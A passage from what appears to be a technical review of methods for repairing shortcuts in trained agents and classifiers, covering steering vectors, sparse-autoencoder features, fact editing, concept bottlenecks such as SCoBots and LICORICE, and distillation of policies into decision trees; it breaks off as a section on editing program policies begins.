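| Random vector | 45% | 57% |
| Contrastive steering | 41% | 52% |
| Vector built from rewards | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 86% | 92% |

Two more elaborate steering methods also failed. The reward-based vector did nearly as well as fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training. The vector caused little off-target damage, since the average path grew only from 4.36 steps to 4.54, compared with 4.59 after fine-tuning.

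In a football simulation, the new vector raised a team's attempted passes from about 13 per match to 64. The researchers held every method to roughly the same overall change in the team's choices. Within this limit, full fine-tuning did not increase passing, but training a small add-on to the network raised it to 56. The team's average goal difference fell from +0.2 to −0.4, though results varied too much between matches to attribute the drop to the extra passing.

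The method does little to support the argument for explanation, because nobody has to know what the vector represents to use it. Poupart and colleagues warn that the vector's effect on behaviour does not establish its meaning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Neural Model Editing* (2026), a second agent learns from rewards how to change a network's weights, and one intended use is removing misleading cues. Neither method requires an explanation, so both would be good baselines for edits that depend on understanding the network.

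### Separating mixed signals

Some channels in the CoinRun and maze agents happened to correspond to single objects, but channels often do not. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a robot policy represents far more quantities than a layer has units. Each unit therefore mixes parts of many quantities, and a single quantity, such as what the gripper is doing, is spread over several units.

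A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation vector *x* as the sum of a few of them:

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*

Each *v* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. For any one input, almost all the *f* values are zero. The vector *b* is constant, and *ε* is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

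‖*ε*‖² + *λ* · (|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + …)

The first term rewards accuracy and the second keeps the number of active features low. Ideally, an autoencoder for the cart would find the directions of (3, 1) and (1, 3) and rewrite (4, 4) as a lamp plus a barrier. A person could then name each feature by looking at the pictures that activate it.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove a shortcut from a classifier that decided whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the right cue (profession) and the wrong one (gender) always led to the same answer, as with the cart's lamp and barrier.

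The repair has four steps:

1. A program estimates how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were zero, and selects the most influential ones. Here there were 67.
2. A person looks at the text that activates each feature and the words it makes more likely, and judges whether it is relevant to the task. The researchers rejected 55, including features that promote words associated with women.
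3. The program sets the rejected features to zero.
4. If necessary, the classifier trains again on the original data.

The researchers tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "matches gender" is how often the answer agreed with the gender stereotype, so 50% would mean gender had no influence. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

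| Classifier | Profession correct | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 single units removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the repaired classifier was about as accurate as one trained on balanced data, although it had never received a labelled example of a male nurse or a female professor. This directly contradicts the idea that explanations of a trained network give people no way to change it. The method also depended on the features being readable. The researchers tried to judge single units instead, but gave up because almost none made sense. A program chose the units in the table with the help of the balanced data, and removing them still worked much less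 well than removing the features.

It would have been useful to compare this with a simpler repair, such as deleting names, pronouns and other gendered words from the biographies before training. Marks and colleagues in effect argue that their method works even if nobody knows the misleading cue in advance, because a person can discover it by examining the features. That would be an advantage, but they had built the cue into the data themselves, so they knew what to look for.

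The experiment is also very different from repairing an agent. The classifier makes one decision per text, and the language model inside it has only 70 million parameters, which was very small even by 2024 standards. Off-target damage would be harder to assess in a model with many tasks, because a feature that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. A feature's name can also mislead by describing when the feature is active but not what it causes, which is the subject of *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026).

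### Repairing robot policies

By 2026, researchers were using sparse autoencoders to repair robot policies. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) deals with policies that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Robots running these policies sometimes close the gripper on empty air, then move to the destination and open it as if they were holding the object.

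The researchers sorted recorded attempts into clean successes, failures with this error and other failures. They noted each feature's peak activation in every attempt, averaged these peaks within each group and gave the feature a score:

score = average in failures with the error − ½ · (average in clean successes + average in other failures)

Including the other failures helps exclude features that are active whenever anything goes wrong. The full method adds further terms for the same purpose and scores features separately for different parts of the picture, such as the gripper or the target object. The researchers selected the top five features for the error and five for clean success. They trained the policy further to weaken the error features and strengthen the success features.

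In two simulators, the share of attempts with the error fell from 55.0% to 33.5% on average, while task success rose from about 34% to 56%. In 50 attempts with a real robot arm, clean successes rose by 20 percentage points. The policies kept 89% of the behaviour that had been sound before the edit. Some of the loss may be due to chance, because a robot policy can succeed once and fail the next time. *Distilling Instructions into Weights* (2026), another study of robot repair, reports an unedited policy whose successes fell to 8 out of 16 on a repeat of the same tests.

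Lee and colleagues tried only one alternative repair, and it was weak. They trained the policies to avoid the actions recorded in failed attempts that showed the error, which cut task success to 0% in one simulator and 4.8% in the other. Ordinary further training on the successful attempts, which they had already collected, would have been a fairer baseline.

Their results suggest that it matters which features people choose. When the researchers scored features over the whole image instead of its separate parts, the error rate fell only to 45.8%. This cruder selection achieved 9 of the 21.5 points of improvement that the more careful one did. Training on randomly chosen features would have shown how much of those 9 points came from the explanation.

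Rewording the instruction is an even simpler baseline. In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, a robot policy misread an instruction and succeeded in only 19 of 128 attempts. The researchers edited its weights to build in the effect of a more explicit wording. A compact version of the edit, with 0.16% as many numbers as the whole policy, raised successes to 102, fixing 86 failures and breaking three attempts that had previously succeeded. But giving the unedited robot the explicit wording worked about as well, with 57 successes in 64 attempts against 54 for the compact edit. The edit's main benefit is that people can keep using the original instruction.

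The researchers also ran the edit on 15 other tasks. Two improved and none got detectably worse. But an improvement can hide some damage. When the robot had to pick up a pair of glasses, successes rose from 22 to 44 out of 64, yet nine of the original 22 successes turned into failures. Again, some of those failures may be due to chance.

### Finding a fact and changing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that the best place to edit a fact in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, is not necessarily where the model stores it.

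The researchers located facts with a method called causal tracing. In one example, a model completes a sentence about which city the Space Needle is in, and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. They then copy the original activations back into a few layers at a time. If this raises the probability to 0.5, for instance, those layers have restored (0.5 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%, of the lost probability, which suggests that they carry much of the information.

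Next, they used an editing method called ROME to replace each fact with a false one by changing the weights of a single layer. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. If a fact's location were a good guide to where to edit, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had found the fact.

Across 652 facts, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. In layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to this model, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had found there (a correlation of −0.13). Yet the average success score in that layer was 99%, and it was above 96% in every other layer tested except the last. The researchers also tried other changes, such as erasing or strengthening facts, but tracing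 never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the network has gathered in other layers. Tracing may therefore correctly show where information passes through the network without showing the best place to intervene. This also weakens the common argument that an explanation must be right because an edit based on it worked. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines this problem. Hilton and colleagues used a similar argument for their CoinRun agent, but they had better evidence than a successful edit alone because they had predicted which kind of failure would increase and which would not.

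Explanations can still be useful for editing despite this result. Tracing shows which layers carry a fact, whereas the features in Marks's classifier helped people decide what to remove. Hase and colleagues also caution that they studied only short factual sentences and a few methods, and that larger models may behave differently.

### Does the approach scale?

These methods don't require a special architecture, as Poupart and colleagues point out, but people still have to do a lot of work on each network. Someone must train the autoencoders, which Marks and colleagues call the main bottleneck for larger models. This only has to be done once, and others can reuse the result if the developers publish it. Someone must also read and judge the features, which was practical by hand for 67 features but would not be for a model with millions.

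There is especially little evidence about large language models acting as agents. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations of network internals come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and that the causes of agents' failures in realistic settings are largely unknown. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, reports that editing activations was not yet competitive with other ways of making a model forget something, and considers changing a piece of knowledge harder than deleting it. The results from game agents fit this pattern, since researchers could make the agents ignore buzzsaws or cheese but did not make the maze agent pursue cheese more strongly.

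The most serious objection is that the features people find are incomplete and entangled. The CoinRun agent could still detect buzzsaws after the edit, and the maze agent could track cheese outside the 11 channels. In Marks's experiment, the autoencoders failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a shortcut could survive in that remainder. Poupart and colleagues accept part of this objection, acknowledging that methods for interpreting trained networks can create illusions and calling for better ways to evaluate them.

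The SCoBots' repair in *Pong* was complete because it removed the opponent from their input. The same change is possible with an opaque network, so the example doesn't show that legible agents allow more complete repairs. Edits inside a network are most valuable when the input can't be changed this way, for example because the misleading cue is spread throughout it or because retraining would cost too much.

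Narrow training may also make an agent's features harder to read. Hilton and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels and had two researchers judge how many of eight features made sense in each. The average was about 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels but only about 20% for those trained on 100, which also completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels. The ratings were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues consider the link between varied training and readable features highly unproven. If it holds, features will often be hardest to read in narrowly trained agents, which are also the most likely to have learned shortcuts. The maze agent is a partial exception. The cheese was always near the same corner in training, but the agent trained on 100,000 different mazes, and its cheese channels were easy to recognise.

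## Agents that decide through named concepts

Edits inside a trained network often change only part of what they target, because the network may represent the same buzzsaw or piece of cheese in several ways. A designer can try to prevent this by adding a layer that turns the network's input into concepts people recognise, such as "the barrier is closed", and making the network choose its actions using only those concepts. Researchers call this layer a concept bottleneck. Delfosse and colleagues, who built the SCoBots agents, trace the basic idea to 2009 and credit Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) with the first systematic study, *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

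### Correcting a concept or removing it

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *LICORICE*, write a policy with a bottleneck as two functions:

*π*(*s*) = *f*(*g*(*s*))

The first, *g*, turns the state *s* into a list of concept values. The second, *f*, picks an action from that list and sees nothing else. A common way to train both is to minimize two losses together:

*L* = *L*(reward) + *λ* · *L*(concepts)

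The reward loss falls as the agent learns to earn more reward. The concept loss falls as the concept values approach the correct labels, which a person or a simulator has to supply. The constant *λ* sets how much the labels count.

Suppose the factory cart has two concepts, "barrier closed" and "lamp lit", each either 1 or 0. If *g* fails to detect a closed yellow barrier, it outputs (0, 0). Someone who notices can overwrite the first value, so that *f* receives (1, 0). If *f* bases the decision on the barrier value, the cart will then stop.

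This doesn't help a cart that relies on the lamp. When the lamp fails at a closed barrier, *g* correctly outputs (1, 0) and the cart still drives on. The error is in *f*, which must stop using the lamp. But fixing the lamp's value at 0 in the finished cart would make it drive through every barrier, because *f* never learned to use the other concept. Removing a concept that an agent depends on therefore requires retraining *f*, although *g* can stay as it is and the bottleneck makes it easy to specify which concepts the new policy may use.

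### How SCoBots pick an action

SCoBots is short for Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents. They have more than one bottleneck, because a list of objects is not enough for most games. An agent also needs to know how the objects relate to each other. Delfosse and colleagues build an agent in four steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen with their type, current and previous position, size, colour and orientation.
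2. Fixed formulas turn this list into relations, such as the horizontal or vertical distance between two objects, an object's speed, or the point where its path will cross another object's position.
3. A small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these numbers.
4. VIPER distils the network into a decision tree.

In *Pong*, for example, the agent's paddle might be at height 100, the ball at 80 and the opponent at 82. The formulas give a vertical distance of 20 to the ball and 18 to the opponent. A tree can then move the paddle towards the ball if the distance to the ball is greater than, say, 5. In *Skiing*, one of the real trees steered right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

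The relational formulas matter more to trees than to networks. Each branch of an ordinary decision tree compares a single number with a threshold, so the tree can't subtract one height from another. When the researchers left the formulas out, the trees did worse in six of nine games. Networks can work out distances themselves, so the neural versions did noticeably worse in only one game, *Seaquest*.

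The table compares SCoBots with agents that learned from pixels. Both kinds trained for 20 million frames, and each score is the average of three training runs. For the "guided" agents, the researchers removed concepts they considered unnecessary and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Pixel agent | SCoBots | Guided SCoBots | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 | 8,503 |
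| *Bowling* | 102 | 107 | 137 | 161 |
| *Boxing* | 90 | 97 | 69 | 4 |
| *Freeway* | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 | 29.6 |
| *Kangaroo* | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| *Pong* | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| *Skiing* | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |
| *Tennis* | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 | −8.3 |

Without guidance, SCoBots did better than the pixel agents in five games and about as well in the other four, so deciding through named concepts did not reduce their performance here. However, the pixel agents were not very strong. The same researchers' pixel agents scored 10,433 in *Asterix* and 13,297 in *Kangaroo* on an older version of the game software with somewhat different settings. The newer version repeats the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, which makes precise play harder. The paper gives no SCoBots scores for the older version, so it is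 unclear whether they would have matched the pixel agents there.

Guidance can also lower scores, as in *Boxing*, where the average fell from 97 to 69. The researchers had removed concepts including the fighters' previous positions and speeds, which left the agent with no direct information about movement. That may explain the drop, although the researchers didn't test this explanation. Readable names make concepts easy to delete, but people can't tell from a name alone whether the agent needs the concept.

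### Repairs in *Pong*, *Kangaroo* and *Skiing*

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the *Pong* agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects, but this did not correct the existing agent. As Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, point out, the repair involved training a new network with the opponent hidden and distilling it again. (Kohler and colleagues repaired a similar policy by editing its code, which needed no retraining.)

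The new agent averaged 17.5 points in ordinary *Pong*, compared with 17.2 before, and it could play when the opponent was invisible. It didn't know where its opponent was, so it couldn't aim away from it, but it won with steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. Judged by score, the repair removed the shortcut without damaging anything else. Training took just under six hours.

The researchers also tried to steer the *Pong* agent with an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball. An agent at the start of training then hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,200, and the trained agents reportedly no longer relied on the opponent. SCoBots make such rewards easy to write, because any concept *g*ᵢ can go straight into a formula:

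*R* = *α*₁*g*₁ + *α*₂*g*₂ + …

A positive *α* rewards the agent for a high value of that concept, and a negative *α* penalizes it.

In *Kangaroo*, the new reward was meant to lead the mother to her joey instead of to the monkeys. The main text describes this reward as based on the distance between mother and joey, but the code in the appendix rewards her for moving left on some floors and right on the others, with a smaller reward for climbing. In effect, the researchers wrote the route into the reward. The guided agents completed the level every time in the evaluation, and their score also rose.

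Delfosse and colleagues needed two attempts on *Skiing*. To give the agent quicker feedback on its turns, they first added a reward based on the horizontal distances to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. The final agents averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance. Delfosse and colleagues write that the agents reached human scores, but by the scores in their table, the agents got about 83% of the way from random play to the human reference. The failed first attempt shows that a designer can still write a wrong reward when the concepts are readable, although this mistake was easy to see by watching the agent stand still.

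### The missing control

All three repairs would also be possible with an opaque agent, but Delfosse and colleagues compared the guided SCoBots with pixel agents trained without them. The pixel agents still saw the opponent in *Pong* and still trained on the original rewards in *Kangaroo* and *Skiing*. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of legibility with the effect of the repairs.

A proper control for *Pong* would train a pixel agent on frames with the opponent removed, then test it in the ordinary game. Neither the SCoBots paper nor its two closest follow-ups include this experiment, though both follow-ups include similar ones.

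In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) trained pixel agents on LazyEnemy, the altered version of *Pong*. These agents averaged 18.1 points there, while agents trained on ordinary *Pong* averaged −12.6. So pixel agents can learn to play without the shortcut once it stops working. This repair alters the opponent's behaviour instead of hiding it, and the results don't show how the retrained agents play ordinary *Pong*. The paper also mentions reproducing the SCoBots' reward repairs in all three games with pixel agents, but it gives no scores that would allow a direct comparison with the SCoBots.

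The second follow-up kept the opponent in view and removed other things. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, blacked out everything in the picture except the objects and trained ordinary networks on what was left. Some agents saw the objects as they normally look, while others saw only plain boxes. Another group received a list of object properties instead of a picture, which is the input closest to that of SCoBots. All of them trained on ordinary *Pong*:

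| What the agent received | *Pong* | LazyEnemy | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full picture | 21 | −4.4 | not reported |
| Objects without background | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| Plain boxes | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by object type | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate picture for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The networks that saw only objects mostly avoided the shortcut, even though nobody could read their decisions. The agents given a list of objects lost every point in LazyEnemy. Blüml and colleagues suggest this is because image networks process neighbouring pixels together, and the ball is next to the paddle at the moment that matters, whereas nothing in a list marks two objects as close. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

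The results also varied between training runs. For plain boxes, the confidence interval in LazyEnemy is −2 to 20, so agents in some of the three runs probably still learned a shortcut. Showing the objects without the background worked more reliably. Agents trained this way still scored 12.1 in LazyEnemy when the game repeated a quarter of their actions at random, while agents shown the full picture scored −7.1.

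Blüml and colleagues conclude that correcting the *Pong* agent does not require symbolic concepts. Delfosse is also an author of this paper, so this is a revision within the same group. The evidence supports their conclusion for *Pong*. Agents that saw only objects still won by 21 points when the opponent disappeared, so a picture without the opponent contains enough information to play well. Retraining a pixel agent on such pictures would therefore very likely work too.

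*Skiing* offers a more direct comparison. In the same paper, researchers trained a pixel agent with a new reward for pointing downhill, going fast and passing gates. Under the game's original scoring, it averaged −3,204, better than both the guided SCoBots and the human reference. This shows that the repair doesn't need a legible agent. It doesn't prove that pixels are better, because the pixel agent had a different reward and trained for 40 million frames instead of 20 million. The new reward used named quantities from the game's memory, such as the skier's speed. Those names helped the researchers write the reward, but the agent didn't have to use them to make decisions.

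In these experiments, legibility still helped most clearly with the diagnosis in *Pong*. Legibility may also save work outside of games. To paint a warning lamp out of every camera image, the cart's engineers would need a program that finds the lamp, and they would already have to write such a program to build a concept bottleneck.

### Getting the objects from a picture

SCoBots got the objects' positions from a program called OCAtari, which read them from the game's memory almost without error. This is a serious limitation, because a factory cart with a camera has no comparable source of object positions.

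Delfosse and colleagues tested how much detection errors matter by dropping 5% of the detections and shifting each object randomly by a few pixels on each axis. Agents trained on this corrupted data performed about as well as before in every game except *Kangaroo*. But these were the neural versions, without the decision tree, so the test provides little evidence about the legible agents. Random errors are also easier to cope with than those of a real detector, which may confuse the same two objects every time.

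Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced OCAtari with a detector that learned to find objects from unlabelled pictures. A second program sorted the objects into types, and a third followed them from frame to frame. The rest of the design was similar, except that they distilled the network into a set of if-then rules instead of a tree. The table gives the scores for the configuration that worked best in each game with the learned detector and rules:

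| Agent | *Pong* | *Boxing* |
|---|---|---|
| Network, objects from memory | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, objects from memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, learned detector | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, learned detector | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Pixel agent | 16.4 | 90.3 |

The complete agent did respectably in *Pong* but lost a lot in *Boxing*, mostly because of the detector. Even the *Pong* result is fragile, since the other three configurations with the detector and rules all scored below zero. In *Skiing*, the detector often mistook trees for the skier, and the researchers did not train an agent on that game.

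Grandien and colleagues observe that errors accumulate when separate parts feed into each other. They also concede that their rules were hard to interpret, because there were many of them, with long lists of conditions, and several could apply at once while recommending different actions. A person trying to repair this agent could read its concepts but would struggle to follow how it used them.

### Concepts that nobody supplied

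A bottleneck can pass on only the concepts that someone included. Kohler and colleagues give the example of *Seaquest*, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. If the list of concepts leaves out the oxygen gauge, the agent cannot learn to watch it. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, an object detector may treat the maze walls as background, and Delfosse and colleagues accept that their agents would need new concepts for mazes.

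A missing concept doesn't always lower the score in training. Blüml and colleagues used masks that removed the maze from *Ms. Pac-Man*, yet agents that saw only the objects scored 5,880, while agents that saw the full picture scored 3,174. The agents that couldn't see the maze could still learn where the walls were by bumping into them, as long as the maze stayed the same.

Leaving out a concept can cause problems that appear only when conditions change. In *Riverraid*, a pilot has to stay above a winding river, and the masks removed its banks. Agents with and without the banks scored almost the same in the ordinary game. When the researchers straightened the river, the agents with the full picture kept 85% of their score, but those that saw only objects kept 37%. The agents that saw only objects had presumably memorised the course of the river. Removing the banks had therefore led to a new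 shortcut that did not show in the training score.

One answer is to let people add missing concepts, which in SCoBots means writing another formula and retraining. But someone first has to realise that a concept is missing, and a decision tree can only show the concepts it has. To discover the problem with the river, a person would have to test the agent on a different river or notice that none of its rules mention the banks.

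### The cost of labels

When concepts come from a network, someone has to supply the correct values for training. An agent may pass through millions of states, far more than people can label. Ye and colleagues designed LICORICE to reduce this work. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The current policy plays, and the program keeps only a random share of the states, because successive frames are nearly identical.
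2. Several copies of the concept network guess the concepts in each remaining state. The program requests labels where the copies disagree most.
3. The concept network *g* trains on the labelled states. Then *g* stays fixed while *f* learns to act.

For concepts with a few possible values, disagreement is one minus the share of copies that give the most common answer. If three of five copies classify a barrier as closed and two as open, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five give the same answer, the disagreement is 0, and the network would probably learn little from a label for that state.

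Repeating the steps matters because a better policy reaches new situations. A cart that crashes at the first crossing never reaches the second, so labels from early training include no examples of barriers there.

LICORICE reached almost the maximum reward in five tasks, using 300 to 500 labels in the three simplest, 3,000 in *Boxing* and 5,000 in *Pong*. An earlier method that labels every state needed between 1 million and 15 million. In a pole-balancing task, the best alternative method with the same 500 labels earned 36% of the maximum reward. However, the labels came from the games' source code or memory rather than from people, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people make labelling mistakes.

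Ye and colleagues also tried using GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, instead of people to label the concepts. With GPT-4o's labels, LICORICE earned 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two simple grid worlds, but less than 25% in the other three tasks. GPT-4o got 82% of the concepts wrong in *Boxing* and 87% in *Pong*, where the concepts are exact positions and movements. Newer models would probably do better, but the experiment illustrates why a few accurate labels can be more useful than many cheap, inaccurate ones.

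### Correcting concepts while the agent runs

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses a concept bottleneck in a game of tag between two teams of robots. One team tries to reach a goal, and the other defends it by tagging the attackers. Each defender's network predicts concepts such as the attackers' strategy, which attacker to chase and whether that attacker is close enough to tag. An expert can overwrite a wrong prediction, and the rest of the network then acts on the corrected value.

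The researchers trained the policies in simulation and ran them on four real robots without further training. The real robots moved differently, so the networks predicted some concepts incorrectly. Zabounidis and colleagues report that correcting the concepts effectively reduced these errors. This is a sensible use of the method, because *f* may still be sound when only *g* performs poorly in new conditions. The agent's behavior also stays the same when nobody intervenes.

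LICORICE includes a more controlled test. In three of the tasks, Ye and colleagues randomly changed each concept with 20% probability, and in the pole-balancing task they added noise to the values. Reward fell considerably, then rose again as they restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most useful. In one grid world, correcting the concept for whether a door was open was enough to change the agent's action.

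Both tests depend on a source of correct values. A person could perhaps tell a robot which strategy the other team is using, but could not correct an object's position many times a second. A program that could do this reliably would be a better concept network, and the agent should use it instead. The corrections are also temporary. A cart that fails to detect one yellow barrier will fail to detect the next, unless someone adds the corrected examples to the training data and trains *g* again. Run-time correction therefore overrides the policy's intermediate concept values instead of its final action.

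### When a concept carries more than its name

The argument for bottlenecks so far rests on the assumption that a concept's value contains only what its name describes. But a network may also encode extra information in the exact value, which researchers call leakage.

Suppose the cart has a single concept, "barrier closed", with a value between 0 and 1. Nobody has supplied a concept for workers on the track, but the cart loses points for hitting them. Training could then produce the following policy, in which *f* stops the cart if the value is above 0.2:

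| Situation | Value of "barrier closed" | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier open, track clear | 0.1 | Drive on |
| Barrier open, worker on track | 0.3 | Stop |
| Barrier closed | 0.9 | Stop |

The concept is correct in every row when rounded to 0 or 1, so it would pass a test of concept accuracy. Suppose an operator sees the value 0.3 at a crossing where the barrier is clearly open and corrects it to 0. The correction is accurate, but it removes the only sign of the worker, so the cart keeps driving.

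The two-part loss encourages this leakage. If the concept loss is the squared error and the true value is 0, predicting 0.3 instead of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.09. Unless *λ* is very large, that increase is small compared with the loss the agent avoids by preventing a collision. The incentive is strongest when the concepts leave out something the agent needs, so a missing concept can cause leakage as well as poor play.

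In some of the agents built by Zabounidis and colleagues, a second list of numbers, called a residual, carries the extra information to *f* alongside the concepts. This reduces the need to encode that information in the concepts, but people can't read or correct the residual. The researchers expect that an agent with a larger residual will rely less on the concepts, so correcting them will have less effect. Their early results suggest this, but they leave a full test to later work.

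They also try to keep information about the concepts out of the residual, using a step called whitening that removes correlations between the two. This can't remove every connection. If a concept takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, its square has zero correlation with it, yet whether the concept is 0 can still be worked out from the square. The researchers often removed the correlations only partly, because doing more made training unstable. After someone corrects a concept, an agent could therefore still act on the old, wrong value through the residual.

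SCoBots avoid most of this problem. Their object positions come from the game's memory and their relations from fixed formulas, so training for reward can't change what a concept means. Grandien and colleagues' detector also learned without reward from the game. LICORICE offers similar protection, because *g* stays fixed while *f* learns from rewards. Ye and colleagues present this as a way to keep the concepts up to date with the policy, but it also removes the incentive to hide information in them.

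Some leakage could remain even then. A worker who partly blocks the view of an open barrier might make *g* less certain and raise its output to 0.3 by accident, and *f* could learn to use that. Rounding the value before *f* receives it would prevent this particular leak. In work on concept models outside reinforcement learning, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) proposed GlanceNets, a design meant to be leak-proof.

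A simple check for leakage is to replace all the concept values with the true ones and let the agent play. If it does worse, *f* was probably using something hidden in the old values. In LICORICE's test with artificial noise, restoring the true values raised the reward, which is mild evidence against severe leakage there.

This check is not possible when the concepts have no labels. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) describes agents for a team game that form their own concepts, which researchers name afterwards by finding the feature that most influences each one. Such a name is itself a post-hoc explanation, and the concept may encode much more than that feature. The unedited agents won all ten test games. Switching off either of two concepts reduced their wins to none, and switching off either of two others reduced them to one in ten. The concepts clearly affect the agents' decisions, but edits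 this destructive are a poor way to remove one unwanted behavior. Forcing a concept to stay on also reduced the win rate, so a repair would probably have to change a concept only in the situations where it misleads the agent.

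## Policies written as programs and rules

A concept bottleneck gives an agent readable inputs, but a neural network may still turn those inputs into actions. This is why Delfosse and colleagues had to train a new network to stop the SCoBots from using the opponent's paddle in *Pong*. If the whole policy were a short program, a person could rewrite the faulty line instead.

Training such a program directly is difficult. Reinforcement learning usually improves a network through many tiny changes to its weights, but there is nothing halfway between rules such as "stop if the lamp is lit" and "stop if the barrier is down". Researchers therefore often train a network first and then copy it into a program. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018), an early example, searched for programs that behaved as much as possible like a trained network.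 The programs could steer a simulated racing car more smoothly than the networks, and they transferred more easily to unfamiliar environments.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

VIPER, the algorithm that produced the SCoBots' trees, comes from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It works like this:

1. The trained network plays the game, and a program records each state together with the network's action.
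2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays the game. In every state it reaches, the program asks the network what it would have done and adds the answer to the records.
4. The algorithm fits a new tree to a sample of all the records so far.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat many times, and the researchers keep the tree that performs best.

Step 3 matters because a copy's small mistakes take it to states that the network never visits. A cart that brakes slightly late ends up closer to the barrier than the network ever came, so records of the network's own driving don't show what to do there. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues made about 40,000 copies of trained networks and found that letting the copy play worked better than training it only on the network's own games (*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, 2025).

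The sample in step 4 favours states where a mistake is expensive. Each record gets the weight

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the future reward if the network acts as usual from state *s*, and the second term is the future reward after the worst available action. For the cart, these might be 50 and 49.9 in an empty corridor, which gives a weight of 0.1, and 50 and 40 at a closed barrier, which gives a weight of 10. The barrier record is then 100 times as likely to enter the sample, so the tree uses more of its limited branches to get barriers right.

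On Atari *Pong*, Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes for a tree with a perfect score, compared with 7,967 without the weights. But Kohler and colleagues found no such advantage when they copied agents for the original Atari game with their own method, INTERPRETER. They suggest several possible reasons, including that they limited the number of leaves instead of the tree's depth.

### A fault that appeared in the copy

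Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. They tried this on a toy version of *Pong* in which a wall replaces the opponent, so the agent only has to keep the ball from getting past its paddle. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests.

To prove that the tree never loses, the researchers described the game and the tree as a long list of linear inequalities. A program called Z3 then searched for any starting position from which the agent would fail to return the ball. It found one near the edge of the screen. When the ball started there, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

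The original network did not fail in this position, so the copying had introduced the fault. The researchers couldn't rule out other faults in the network, because they had no practical way to run the same proof on it. They examined the failure, found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a test at the top of the tree that picks a safer action there. When they ran the proof again, Z3 found no remaining way to lose. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem, but this changes the game rather than the agent's decisions.

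Adding the test repaired the tree quickly and completely, at least in the toy game. The proof took less than five seconds and covered every starting position the researchers specified, whereas the faulty tree had passed ordinary trials on sample games. But the proof requires an exact description of how the game works. Bastani and colleagues lacked one for Atari *Pong*, so they could not prove that their larger tree never loses.

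### Changing a line of code

Kohler and colleagues designed INTERPRETER to produce programs that people can edit. It copies a network much as VIPER does, with two main changes.

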